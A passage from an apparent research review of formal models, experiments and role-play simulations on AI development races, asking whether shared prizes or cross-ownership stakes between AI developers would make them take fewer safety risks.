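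A controlling founder's personal investments may matter more than a large stake held by someone without control. *The dynamics of preemptive and follower investments with overlapping ownership* (Zormpas and Ruble, 2021) describes the case where one shareholder controls a company and the other owners are silent. The weight λ on the rival's profits is then the controlling shareholder's share of the rival divided by their share of the company. A founder who controls a company with a 10% stake and owns 2% of a rival would give the rival's profits a weight of 0.2. An investor who owned 30% of both companies but had no influence would not change that weight.

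The formula is undefined for a controller with no financial interest in either company, because it divides zero by zero. Anthropic's Class F share is close to this case, since it carries votes but no claim on profits. The co-founders behind it may own other shares that carry such a claim. But if they choose precautions mainly for reasons other than profit, the financial weights will not predict their choices.

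If managers are paid in their own company's shares, a one-way stake gives the holder's managers an interest in the issuer's success, because their shares gain value when the issuer wins part of the prize for the holder. The issuer's managers gain no such interest in the holder's success. Bonuses for being first reduce the effect. For example, if e = 1, the holder owns 25% of the issuer, and the holder's managers are rewarded half for the share price and half for beating the issuer, the stake lowers their enmity to 0.875 instead of 0.75.

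The Salop–O'Brien weights are a modelling convention that economists disagree about. Vravosinos (2023), in *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition*, accepts them as the standard approach to common ownership but argues that they have serious deficiencies. In his alternative, shareholders bargain over what the company should do, and some of the policy conclusions reverse.

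### Published contests with shared ownership

Economists have studied contests between companies that own shares in one another, though mostly to understand spending and competition rather than safety. *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions* (Konrad, 2005) analyses a contest in which every company pays for its effort and only the one that makes the greatest effort wins. One company owns a minority stake in another but does not control it. As in the race model with e = 1, the stake makes winning worth less to the company that holds it and does not change what winning is worth to the company it partly owns.

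The effect of a stake also depends on which company holds it. In a contest whose prize is worth 10 to the strongest company, 9 to the second and 5 to a third, Konrad's formulas give an expected total effort of 8.55 when no company owns a stake in another. If the second company owns 20% of the strongest, effort falls by 30%, to 5.95, and the strongest company becomes more likely to win. If the strongest company owns 20% of the second, effort falls by only 8%, to 7.84, and the second company becomes the more likely winner. A larger stake can make the strongest company stop competing, which may let the third company win. Effort in this contest is money rather than risk, so the results show how stakes change a company's desire to win, but not how it would weigh that desire against the risk of a disaster.

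*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) does include disaster in its model, in which two rivals decide when to deploy a powerful AI. Deployment costs I, the AI is safe with probability π, and a safe AI is worth V, of which the loser receives a share S. A rival prefers deploying first to deploying second once V exceeds I/(π(1 − 2S)). The factor 1 − 2S also appears in the numerator for reciprocal stakes and has a similar effect here. A share of 10% raises the threshold by a quarter, a share of 25% doubles it, and a share of 40% makes it five times as high. With an equal split, going first is not better at any value of V.

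The cost of a disaster is missing from Tan's threshold because both rivals suffer it equally, whichever of them deploys. But that cost affects how much sharing society needs. If the expected cost of disaster to each rival equals the cost of deployment, the loser's share has to be a third to prevent deployment earlier than is best for the two rivals together. If the expected cost of disaster is ten times the cost of deployment, the share has to be 48%. Tan has windfall clauses in mind rather than ownership stakes, but a stake that paid out in the same way would have the same effect.

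Tan also considers rivals that each believe their own AI is safer than the other's. Going first then seems to each of them a way to prevent a disaster as well as win a prize, and this motive grows with the severity of the possible disaster. Tan calculates it for a winner-takes-all race. Adding an equal split of profits to the same payoffs does not remove it, because a company that receives half of its rival's profits is still harmed by its rival's mistakes.

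A more worrying result from Zormpas and Ruble's model is that partial stakes can make the first company invest earlier. Two identical companies wait for a new market to grow. The first to invest earns monopoly profits until the second invests, after which they share the market. Each company gives the other's value a weight λ, which equals the size of each stake when the shareholdings are reciprocal.

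After the first company enters, the second considers how much its own entry would hurt the first. Suppose a monopoly earns 10 and each of two competitors earns 4. Entering would earn the second company 4 but cost the first company 6. With λ = 0.25, the second company counts a quarter of that loss and values its entry at 2.5, so it waits until the market is 1.6 times as large as it would have required without the stake. The first company therefore expects a longer monopoly, which makes being first more valuable, so both companies try to invest sooner. The effect can reverse if shared ownership also softens competition enough to make being second more profitable. A later paper, *Strategic capacity investment with overlapping ownership* (Zormpas and Ruble, 2024), also lets companies choose the size of their investment, and the first company then enters earlier but on a smaller scale.

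*Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation* (Shelegia and Spiegel, 2024) also finds opposing effects when rivals own shares in each other. A company takes some account of the harm its innovations do to its rival, which discourages investment. But the stakes also change how the companies compete on price, and so how much an innovation is worth to them. The overall effect on consumers depends on the size and symmetry of the stakes, among other things.

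The conflict with the race model comes from two assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues fix the size of the prize, whereas in Zormpas and Ruble's model a friendlier second company makes the first company's prize larger. Zormpas and Ruble also leave out the risk of disaster. In their model, a stake shrinks the advantage of going first by a factor of 1 − λ, but any remaining advantage is enough to make a company hurry, because hurrying carries no risk of disaster. AI developers do face that risk, so a smaller advantage could make them more careful. But a developer that expected its part-owner to hold back after losing might see more reason to finish first.

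## What other formal race models say about rivalry and sharing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, and only the winner's choice affects the chance of disaster. Economists and political scientists have since built models without these assumptions. Some lead to different conclusions about what rivals would need to share, and two imply that milder rivalry can make restraint harder.

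### What a month's delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which every lab's work adds to the danger, whether or not that lab wins. Each of N AI labs decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Slower progress on capabilities leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win the prize.

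The model turns on how much a month's delay has to reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Gan calls this amount the lab's hurdle, and measures it by how far the industry's cumulative hazard would fall if every lab delayed by a month. (A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a small hazard is almost the same as a probability.)

Suppose three labs are worth $100 billion each, and a month's delay by all of them would cut the hazard by 0.6%. If only one lab delays, the hazard falls by 0.2%, which is worth $0.2 billion to each lab and $0.6 billion to the three together. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, the lab that delays loses $0.25 billion because its money arrives later. The delay would benefit the group, but the lab refuses because two-thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals. This hazard externality raises the reduction in hazard that a month's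 delay by all N labs must achieve before a lab is willing to delay, from r, the monthly discount rate, to Nr, which is 0.75% here.

The contest for the prize raises the hurdle much further. In Gan's main scenario, a month's delay also reduces the lab's chance of winning by an amount worth $2.5 billion. The total cost is now $2.75 billion, so the lab delays only if the industry's hazard would fall by about 8.3%. In general,

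hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The scenario has κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so a lab that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning.

The next table gives Gan's results for three labs. The takeoff period runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule, every lab has the same research share, set to maximise the labs' joint value.

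| | Hurdle (per month) | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. The strength of the contest is therefore chosen to fit the assumed speed, and nobody has measured it. A rule that almost stopped research for years would also be hard to keep in place. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

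The contest's share of the danger depends on whether one first ends the contest or first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research. Ending the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule achieves. If each lab already counted all the hazard from its own research, the risk would be 33%, and ending the contest would then provide only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that bears a third of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement, or 44% if the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%.

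### Sharing the prize or sharing everything

Gan does not consider cross-ownership, but the model's payoffs are easy to extend to it. Suppose first that the three labs agree to split the prize equally, and each receives its share when it finishes its own AI. The $2.5 billion cost of delay then disappears. A lab that delays still bears the whole $0.25 billion cost of waiting but gets only a third of the benefit, so its hurdle is Nr and the risk is 12%. If every lab were paid as soon as the winner finished, the hurdle would be slightly lower, at 0.5%.

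Now suppose each lab has a claim to a third of the whole value of every lab, including itself. It still receives a third of the benefit of its own delay, but it now bears only a third of the loss. Its hurdle falls to r, as under the common rule, and the risk is 6%. This arrangement removes both the contest and the hazard externality, whereas sharing only the prize removes just the contest.

If each lab instead holds a smaller share α of every rival, the hurdle is

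N[1 − (N − 1)α]r + κ(N − 1)π(1 − Nα).

The table below applies this formula to Gan's scenario. The risks come from Gan's results for other races with the same hurdles. Using them here assumes that the hurdle still determines the equilibrium when labs own parts of one another.

| Sharing among three labs | Hurdle (per month) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 75% |
| 13.5% of each rival | 5.0% | 53% |
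| 23% of each rival | 2.75% | 33% |
| Equal split of the prize only | 0.75% | 12% |
| One-third of each rival | 0.25% | 6% |

Moderate stakes reduce risk more in Gan's model than in the 2013 model. With three teams, an enmity of 1, μ = 1 and public capabilities, the 2013 model also gives a 75% risk without sharing, but stakes of 13.5% lower it only to 69%. One reason is that a team's safety cuts matter in the 2013 model only if it wins, and a winner that owes part of its prize to others has less to lose. In Gan's model, a lab's haste endangers its holdings in its rivals as well as its own business.

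Even so, the stakes in the table are large. At 13.5%, each lab gives up 27% of its value to the other two, and one-way stakes would have less effect. Gan's model assumes that labs care only about money, so the figures don't account for dislike and fear. Even the common rule leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so its 6% is the best result for the labs but not necessarily for the public.

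### Publishing findings and limiting speed

Labs could also share their discoveries. Gan shows that if every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately and in full, each would choose the same pace as under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so a lab's share of the benefits of speed would match its share of the hazard.

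Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and a lab that keeps some of its research private has a reason to speed up that work. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals would see the published findings.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Audits might still push labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Racing labs would offset part of the reduction in risk by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

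A single lab can't do much alone. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. Labs might therefore want an agreement on speed, but competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law. Gan argues that the model supports treating rules on pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output. Gan does not argue for an exemption from competition law, because the model has no prices or customer demand and can't show that an exemption would be harmless. Any agreement on speed would also need monitoring, since a lab that secretly sped up would improve its odds.

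### The number of competitors

Mergers and joint projects reduce the number of developers, which lowers the risk in Gan's model. Going from two labs to four raises the hurdle from 5.0% to 10.6% and the risk from 53% to 81%, and the four labs spend as much on research as the model allows. These figures assume that the industry's hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may respond by slowing down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

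*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to a seminar abstract for the paper, the University of Illinois' *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (2026), the chance of catastrophe depends on the winner's ratio of speed to safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed.

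They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving the technology to do them more harm than good. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Equity in rivals could weaken this reasoning, because a firm would gain something from a rival's safe victory without racing itself.

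Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises it if there are more. A merger that pools two companies' computing power is therefore more promising when few competitors remain.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. They find that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with the value that each lab keeps anyway. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times that value, and rivals speed up if it is smaller. The two results are compatible because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model the winner takes the only prize.

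### When a laggard takes the risk

Gan's labs are identical, so the model can't show what happens when one developer is behind. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states whose knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy the technology without risk. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, each 1 lower than on the 2013 scale.

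If two equally advanced states both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth −e/2, where e is enmity, the loss to a state if its rival wins. Suppose that deploying the safer version has a 10% chance of ending the race, including a 1% chance of a disaster. A state that deploys avoids an expected loss of e/2 in that 10% of cases but adds a 1% chance of losing 1. It gains if 0.1 × e/2 > 0.01, or e > 0.2. Below that level of enmity, both states can wait until the technology is safe.

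A laggard is less likely than the leader to win by waiting, but deploying early is more dangerous for it because it knows less. Stafford and colleagues find that it waits if enmity is moderate or if its technology has little chance of working. If enmity is high and its technology is fairly good, it deploys immediately. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can achieve the same performance with a version that it understands better. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might.

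Most changes in this model can raise or lower the risk depending on the circumstances, but higher enmity never lowers it. This supports efforts to reduce hostility, but Stafford and colleagues always assume that the rivals reach the safest equilibrium available, which real rivals might not do.

Sharing safety research has less predictable effects. In one example with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% each time. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits as well. A joint venture that lowered the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would become willing to deploy. A large enough improvement would still help. This problem is more likely when enmity is low, because bitter rivals would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

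### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to stop racing. Under the agreement they model, the laggard stops its own research. In return, each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes. If the agreement holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only the leader is testing new technology.

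The pact, in which the leader pays the laggard to drop out, often works only if the gap between them is moderate. In one example, both sides accept it when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to try to win, and if it is three, the leader doesn't see the laggard as enough of a threat to pay off. When progress short of transformative AI is worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind may drop out without any payment.

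Higher stakes can make this agreement easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's cost in the same example from 4 to 1 per period, the agreement fails at every gap. The laggard would gladly accept it, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share anything.

Sharing knowledge can get a laggard to stop racing when payments cannot. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap between them grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has to keep its promise. In other cases only payments work, particularly when discoveries are rare and the leader would have to keep paying for a long time.

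Shares in the leader would avoid part of this problem if courts protected them, because the leader could not simply stop paying. Rival states have no court above them to provide that protection. Owning shares also does not by itself oblige a laggard to stop its research. It would stop only if its stake made racing unattractive.

For some parameter values, the laggard keeps the pact even if the leader cannot see its research, for example because accidents would be very harmful or transformative AI is still far away. Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The precedent is imperfect, since some studies have found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons.

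### How a damaging race can encourage restraint

Fudenberg and Koh also find that rivals may cooperate because they fear a race. Their two firms develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of that maximum. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

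Suppose that a firm's profits grow by 20% a year from its own full-speed progress and shrink by 10% a year from its rival's, and that a firm that paces progresses at half speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. If racing also brings a constant disaster hazard of 6% a year, which exceeds the 5 percentage points of growth it adds, both firms are better off pacing.

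Now suppose the rivalry is milder and b is 5%. Racing gives growth of 15% a year and pacing 7.5%, so racing adds 7.5 percentage points for the same 6% hazard. Both firms now prefer to race together, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium. With a constant hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(a − b), and a lower b raises this minimum.

Even when both firms prefer pacing, they may still race, because racing is also an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)a, which is 10% in both examples. At a hazard of 6% and b = 10%, each firm paces or races according to what it expects the other to do.

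Unlike a lower b, ownership stakes move money between the firms without changing how much the race reduces their combined profits. Two equally advanced firms earn the same as each other whether they both race or both pace, so swapping equal stakes does not change which outcome they prefer. The swap could still weaken the threat that supports pacing, if a firm were reluctant to race against a company it partly owned. Zormpas and Ruble's investment model includes a similar reluctance.

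Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In the example with b = 10%, a hazard of 6% and a discount rate of 20%, pacing can last only if new models become public within about 17 months of their development. At a hazard of 5.5%, the limit is about 8 months. If the hazard is high enough, pacing is possible at any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working at the companies could reveal progress sooner.

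### Why the models disagree

In all these models, a developer that gains more from being first takes more risk if its rivals' behaviour stays the same. The models differ in how rivals respond. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, and in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model a successful deployment ends the race. A developer has no reason to fear a rival's reply in either model, so higher enmity never makes the race safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, and in Stafford and Trager's, the race can continue for years after one side speeds up or breaks a promise. The more damaging that race would be, the more each side has to lose by starting it. Reducing enmity is therefore most clearly useful near the end of a race, when one side could win before the other had time to respond.

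The value of a large lead depends on whether the leader can prevent the laggard from winning. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, so a leader can guarantee that it won't be overtaken and can take more precautions as its lead grows. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a laggard that deploys always has some chance of success, whatever the leader does, so a hostile laggard that is moderately far behind can be more dangerous than an equal.

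Secrecy can reduce risk in the 2013 model because teams cut their precautions when they learn they are close together. This argument is weaker if luck also affects who wins, since Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that even equally matched teams may then be careful. In Gan's contest, which includes the same kind of luck, halving the effect of a head start lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. Fudenberg and Koh add a benefit of openness that no one-shot model can include, because a firm can respond only to a move it has seen.

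Shared technology looks dangerous in the 2013 model and helpful in Gan's because the models cover different amounts of sharing. In the 2013 model, a single transfer helps the laggard catch up, and both teams can still compete over later advances. Gan's result requires every lab to publish everything at once, which leaves nothing to compete over. Partial sharing between two companies is closer to the single transfer.

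The models also differ on whether splitting the winnings is enough. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the whole financial advantage of deploying first, but in Gan's it still leaves labs with a hurdle three times as high as the common rule's. This is because the cost of a disaster doesn't affect the choice that Tan's rivals face, whereas Gan's labs each add to the danger through their own research and can reduce it by slowing down. If Gan's assumption is closer to the truth, a claim on a rival's entire value would do more for safety than a claim only on its winnings, because the owner would also lose money if its own haste destroyed the rival.

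## Experiments and simulations of races, spite and shared prizes

Race models assume that developers work out what each choice is worth to them and pick the best one. Experiments with paid volunteers can test whether people behave this way, although the payments are small and the games are much simpler than AI development.

### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned a race model into a two-person game. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

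Each participant played the role of a company racing one rival. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step and an unsafe one. An unsafe step took a player 1.5 times as far as a safe one and, whatever the rival did, earned 1.4 more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each.

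A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe steps would each earn 59 points. If both always chose unsafe steps, they would each earn an average of 61 points in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

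Participants in the 60% and 90% groups both chose unsafe steps 56% of the time, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90%. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose unsafe steps 64% of the time. This comparison is less reliable because they recruited the groups at different times and from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in behaviour was not significant once the analysis controlled for such differences between the groups.

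Theory predicts a much sharper response to risk than people showed. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that in one version of its evolutionary model, where players copy successful strategies, unsafe choices fall from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. The model matched the human data only when it included a lot of random behaviour. If people hardly react to such a large change in their own risk, they might also hardly react to a small stake in a rival.

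The odds that a participant would choose an unsafe step were more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe step as after a safe one. If the rival's choice caused this difference, a stake that made one company more careful could also make its rival more careful.

The finding in the experiment's title is weaker. Among participants who had just played safe against a rival who also played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step further behind. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out each participant's first move (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just taken an unsafe step, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the results as causal.

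Unsafe steps put a player ahead, so leaders tend to be people who were already taking risks. This could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. But the rules also give laggards a purely financial reason to be unsafe. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is certain to lose earns more from an unsafe step and risks nothing. Laggards in this game could therefore take more risks even if they don't fear falling behind.

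All three groups competed for the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether people are more careful when they have less to gain from winning. Older tournament experiments are more useful here, and Fernández Domingos and Han note in their review of them that people often take greater risks when a contest is closer to winner-takes-all. Sharing the prize should then make people more cautious, although few of those experiments involved a race in which risky steps made players faster but also put them in more danger.

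### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People made unsafe choices 56% of the time.

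GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average but behaved differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the rival's previous choice provided 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The researchers also found eleven common patterns of play. The human participants showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

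The instructions strongly affected the language models' choices. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as having one of six levels of risk-taking, and moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore get almost any level of caution by changing the description.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven above. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the expected payoff only 17% of the time. When the researchers changed the game's story but kept its rules, the model's share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. Stronger models may understand the game much better, but sensible-looking choices don't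 prove that they do.

Races with three to five companies did not clearly support the prediction that more competitors mean more risk. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe steps 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose them between 84% and 87% of the time. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the races did not isolate the effect of the number of competitors.

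These races between language models are weak evidence about human developers. The models have no salary or shares at stake, and one sentence in a prompt sets their attitude to risk, which isn't true of a company's leaders. The method is more useful as a cheap way to find confusing instructions before researchers pay people to play. The results would be more directly relevant if a company let a model decide how carefully to proceed, but the company would then need to test that model in that role.

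### What people will pay to beat a rival

Economists have run many more experiments on contests in which people spend money to win a prize. In a standard version, the Tullock contest, each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If two players compete for a prize of 60 and care only about money, each should spend 15. Each then has an even chance of winning and earns 15 on average, so the contest wastes half of the prize.

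People usually spend much more than predicted. *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) reports that spending in earlier experiments was 50% to 200% above the prediction. With a prize of 60, that would be 22.5 to 45 each. If both players spent 45, each would lose 15 on average. Practice reduces the overspending but doesn't eliminate it.

If AI developers behave similarly, financial models underestimate how hard they will race. The remedy depends on why people overspend. Kimbrough and Sheremeta list three explanations from other researchers: people make mistakes, misjudge their chances, or enjoy winning for its own sake. People may also act out of spite, paying to make a rival worse off. Herrmann and Orzen (2008), in *The appearance of homo rivalis*, set out to measure how much spite matters in these contests. They also showed that a concern for fairness could,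 in theory, produce the same overspending. Someone who hates ending up poorer than a rival has more to lose from defeat, even if they would be happy with an equal division.

Sharing the prize should work better against some of these motives than others, as a simple extension of the standard contest shows. Let v be the prize and α the share of it that the winner gives to the loser. Let σ be how much a player would pay to make the rival one unit poorer, and w how much winning is worth for its own sake. In equilibrium, each player spends

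((1 − 2α)(1 + σ)v + w)/4.

Suppose that two players compete for a prize of 60 and each spends 22.5, which is 50% more than the 15 expected of players who care only about money. Either spite (σ = 0.5) or a love of winning (w = 30) could explain the extra spending. If the winner gives the loser a quarter of the prize, spending falls to 11.25 each for spiteful players and 15 each for players who love winning. With an equal split, spiteful players spend nothing, because winning no longer makes either player richer than the other, while players who love winning still spend 7.5 each.

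Ownership stakes could therefore offset spite about money, since a player with a claim on half of the winnings has nothing to resent. A wish to be first is more like the dislike and fear in the earlier calculations, which remain even when rivals share all the money. Scientists and founders who want credit for building the first powerful AI may have this motive even if they own shares in every competitor.

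### Paying a rival not to fight

Kimbrough and Sheremeta tested whether players could avoid a contest over a prize, again worth 60, by paying each other. In one version, the first player could offer the second a payment to give up any claim to the prize. Fighting should be worth 15 to each player, so the theory predicts that the first player will offer 15 and the second will accept, leaving the first with 45.

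Binding offers reduced conflict, but second players still rejected about 30% of them, even though the offers were much closer to an equal split than the theory predicts. Rejecting an offer lowers payoffs when people overspend in the contest that follows. If each player spends 22.5, each earns only 7.5 on average from fighting. Second players may have rejected offers they saw as unfair, as people often do in bargaining experiments with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

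This suggests that a laggard may refuse a deal that would leave it better off if the leading developer would gain much more. The risk applies to agreements in which the leader compensates the laggard, such as the trade of knowledge for restraint that Stafford and Trager modelled.

In another version, the second player could take the payment and fight anyway. A selfish player would always do so, and a first player who expected this would offer nothing. Allowing these payments still reduced the cost of conflict, though by less than binding payments did. Avoided contests accounted for 39% of the reduction, and lower spending in the contests that did take place accounted for the other 61%. With binding payments, avoided contests accounted for 87% of the reduction.

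The second version is closer to an ownership stake, because a company that holds shares in its rival remains free to race. This version also provides some evidence that a transfer of money can make rivals less aggressive even when it doesn't change what they gain by winning, perhaps out of gratitude or obligation. Buying shares in a rival AI company is less personal, and the buyer usually expects to profit, so it may create less goodwill.

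### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

In the experiments so far, a few people make simple choices. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game with many more options. Teams play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies from both countries, and they can invest in AI research, negotiate, spy on each other or go to war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

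Players often created joint organisations midway through a game, such as an industry collaboration on safety or a partnership between a government and a company. Late in the game, the Chinese government often nationalised its technology companies, while American companies joined public–private partnerships. These partnerships often left the final decision to deploy the most advanced AI to the company, so the teams pooled their resources but did not share control over the most important decision for safety.

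Cooperation between the two countries was harder. They agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and in those games at least one team usually cheated. Some teams paused development at an earlier stage, which often led to a better outcome. But no team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI chose to delay because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this option in almost every game.

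In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the losing side often saw a rival's victory as a threat to its existence. The researchers came to regard a promise to respect each other's autonomy as critical to a good outcome. Such a promise would reduce enmity by making defeat less frightening, but only if the losing side believed it. The researchers found no easy way for a state to prove it would keep its word after winning.

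This is weak evidence about how real governments and companies would behave, partly because players had no money, career or country at risk. The findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game, judged the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly give frequencies in words such as "common" rather than counts. The rules may also have encouraged some of the behaviour. For example, teams could act in secret, and after a treaty the facilitator privately asked each team whether it wanted to break the agreement.

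The games suggest problems that the designer of a joint project should prepare for, such as secret research by a member or an attack by an outsider. But they can't show whether joint ownership makes a race safer, because nobody compared otherwise similar games with and without it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider joint ventures a good starting point but think extreme risks also require binding agreements and technical checks on compliance.

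### An experiment on ownership and safety

None of these studies gives players a share in a rival's winnings while they decide how careful to be. There is evidence that payments reduce conflict and that people take more risks when the winner takes everything, but these studies don't test whether owning part of a rival makes people more careful.

Fernández Domingos and Han's race game could easily include a shared prize, with the winner giving the loser a fixed share. The table shows how this would change the incentive to take unsafe steps. It gives the average gain from taking one unsafe step instead of none in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe. A player who takes no unsafe steps ties with the rival and earns 59 points.

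| Loser's share of the prize | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +50 | +44 | +40 |
| 25% | +25 | +21 | +18 |
| 40% | +11 | +7 | +4 |
| 50% | +1 | −3 | −5 |

Without sharing, a single unsafe step wins the whole prize at little risk, which may help explain why people chose so many unsafe steps. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% barely changes the temptation to take one, but giving the loser a quarter of the prize halves it. Changing the loser's share could therefore affect behaviour much more clearly than changing the risk did.

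The new experiment should also make a setback destroy both players' earnings, as a disaster does in most race models. Giving a randomly chosen player a head start would show whether falling behind causes people to take risks. Researchers could then give a one-way stake to either the leader or the laggard, to test the prediction that it matters more when the laggard holds it.

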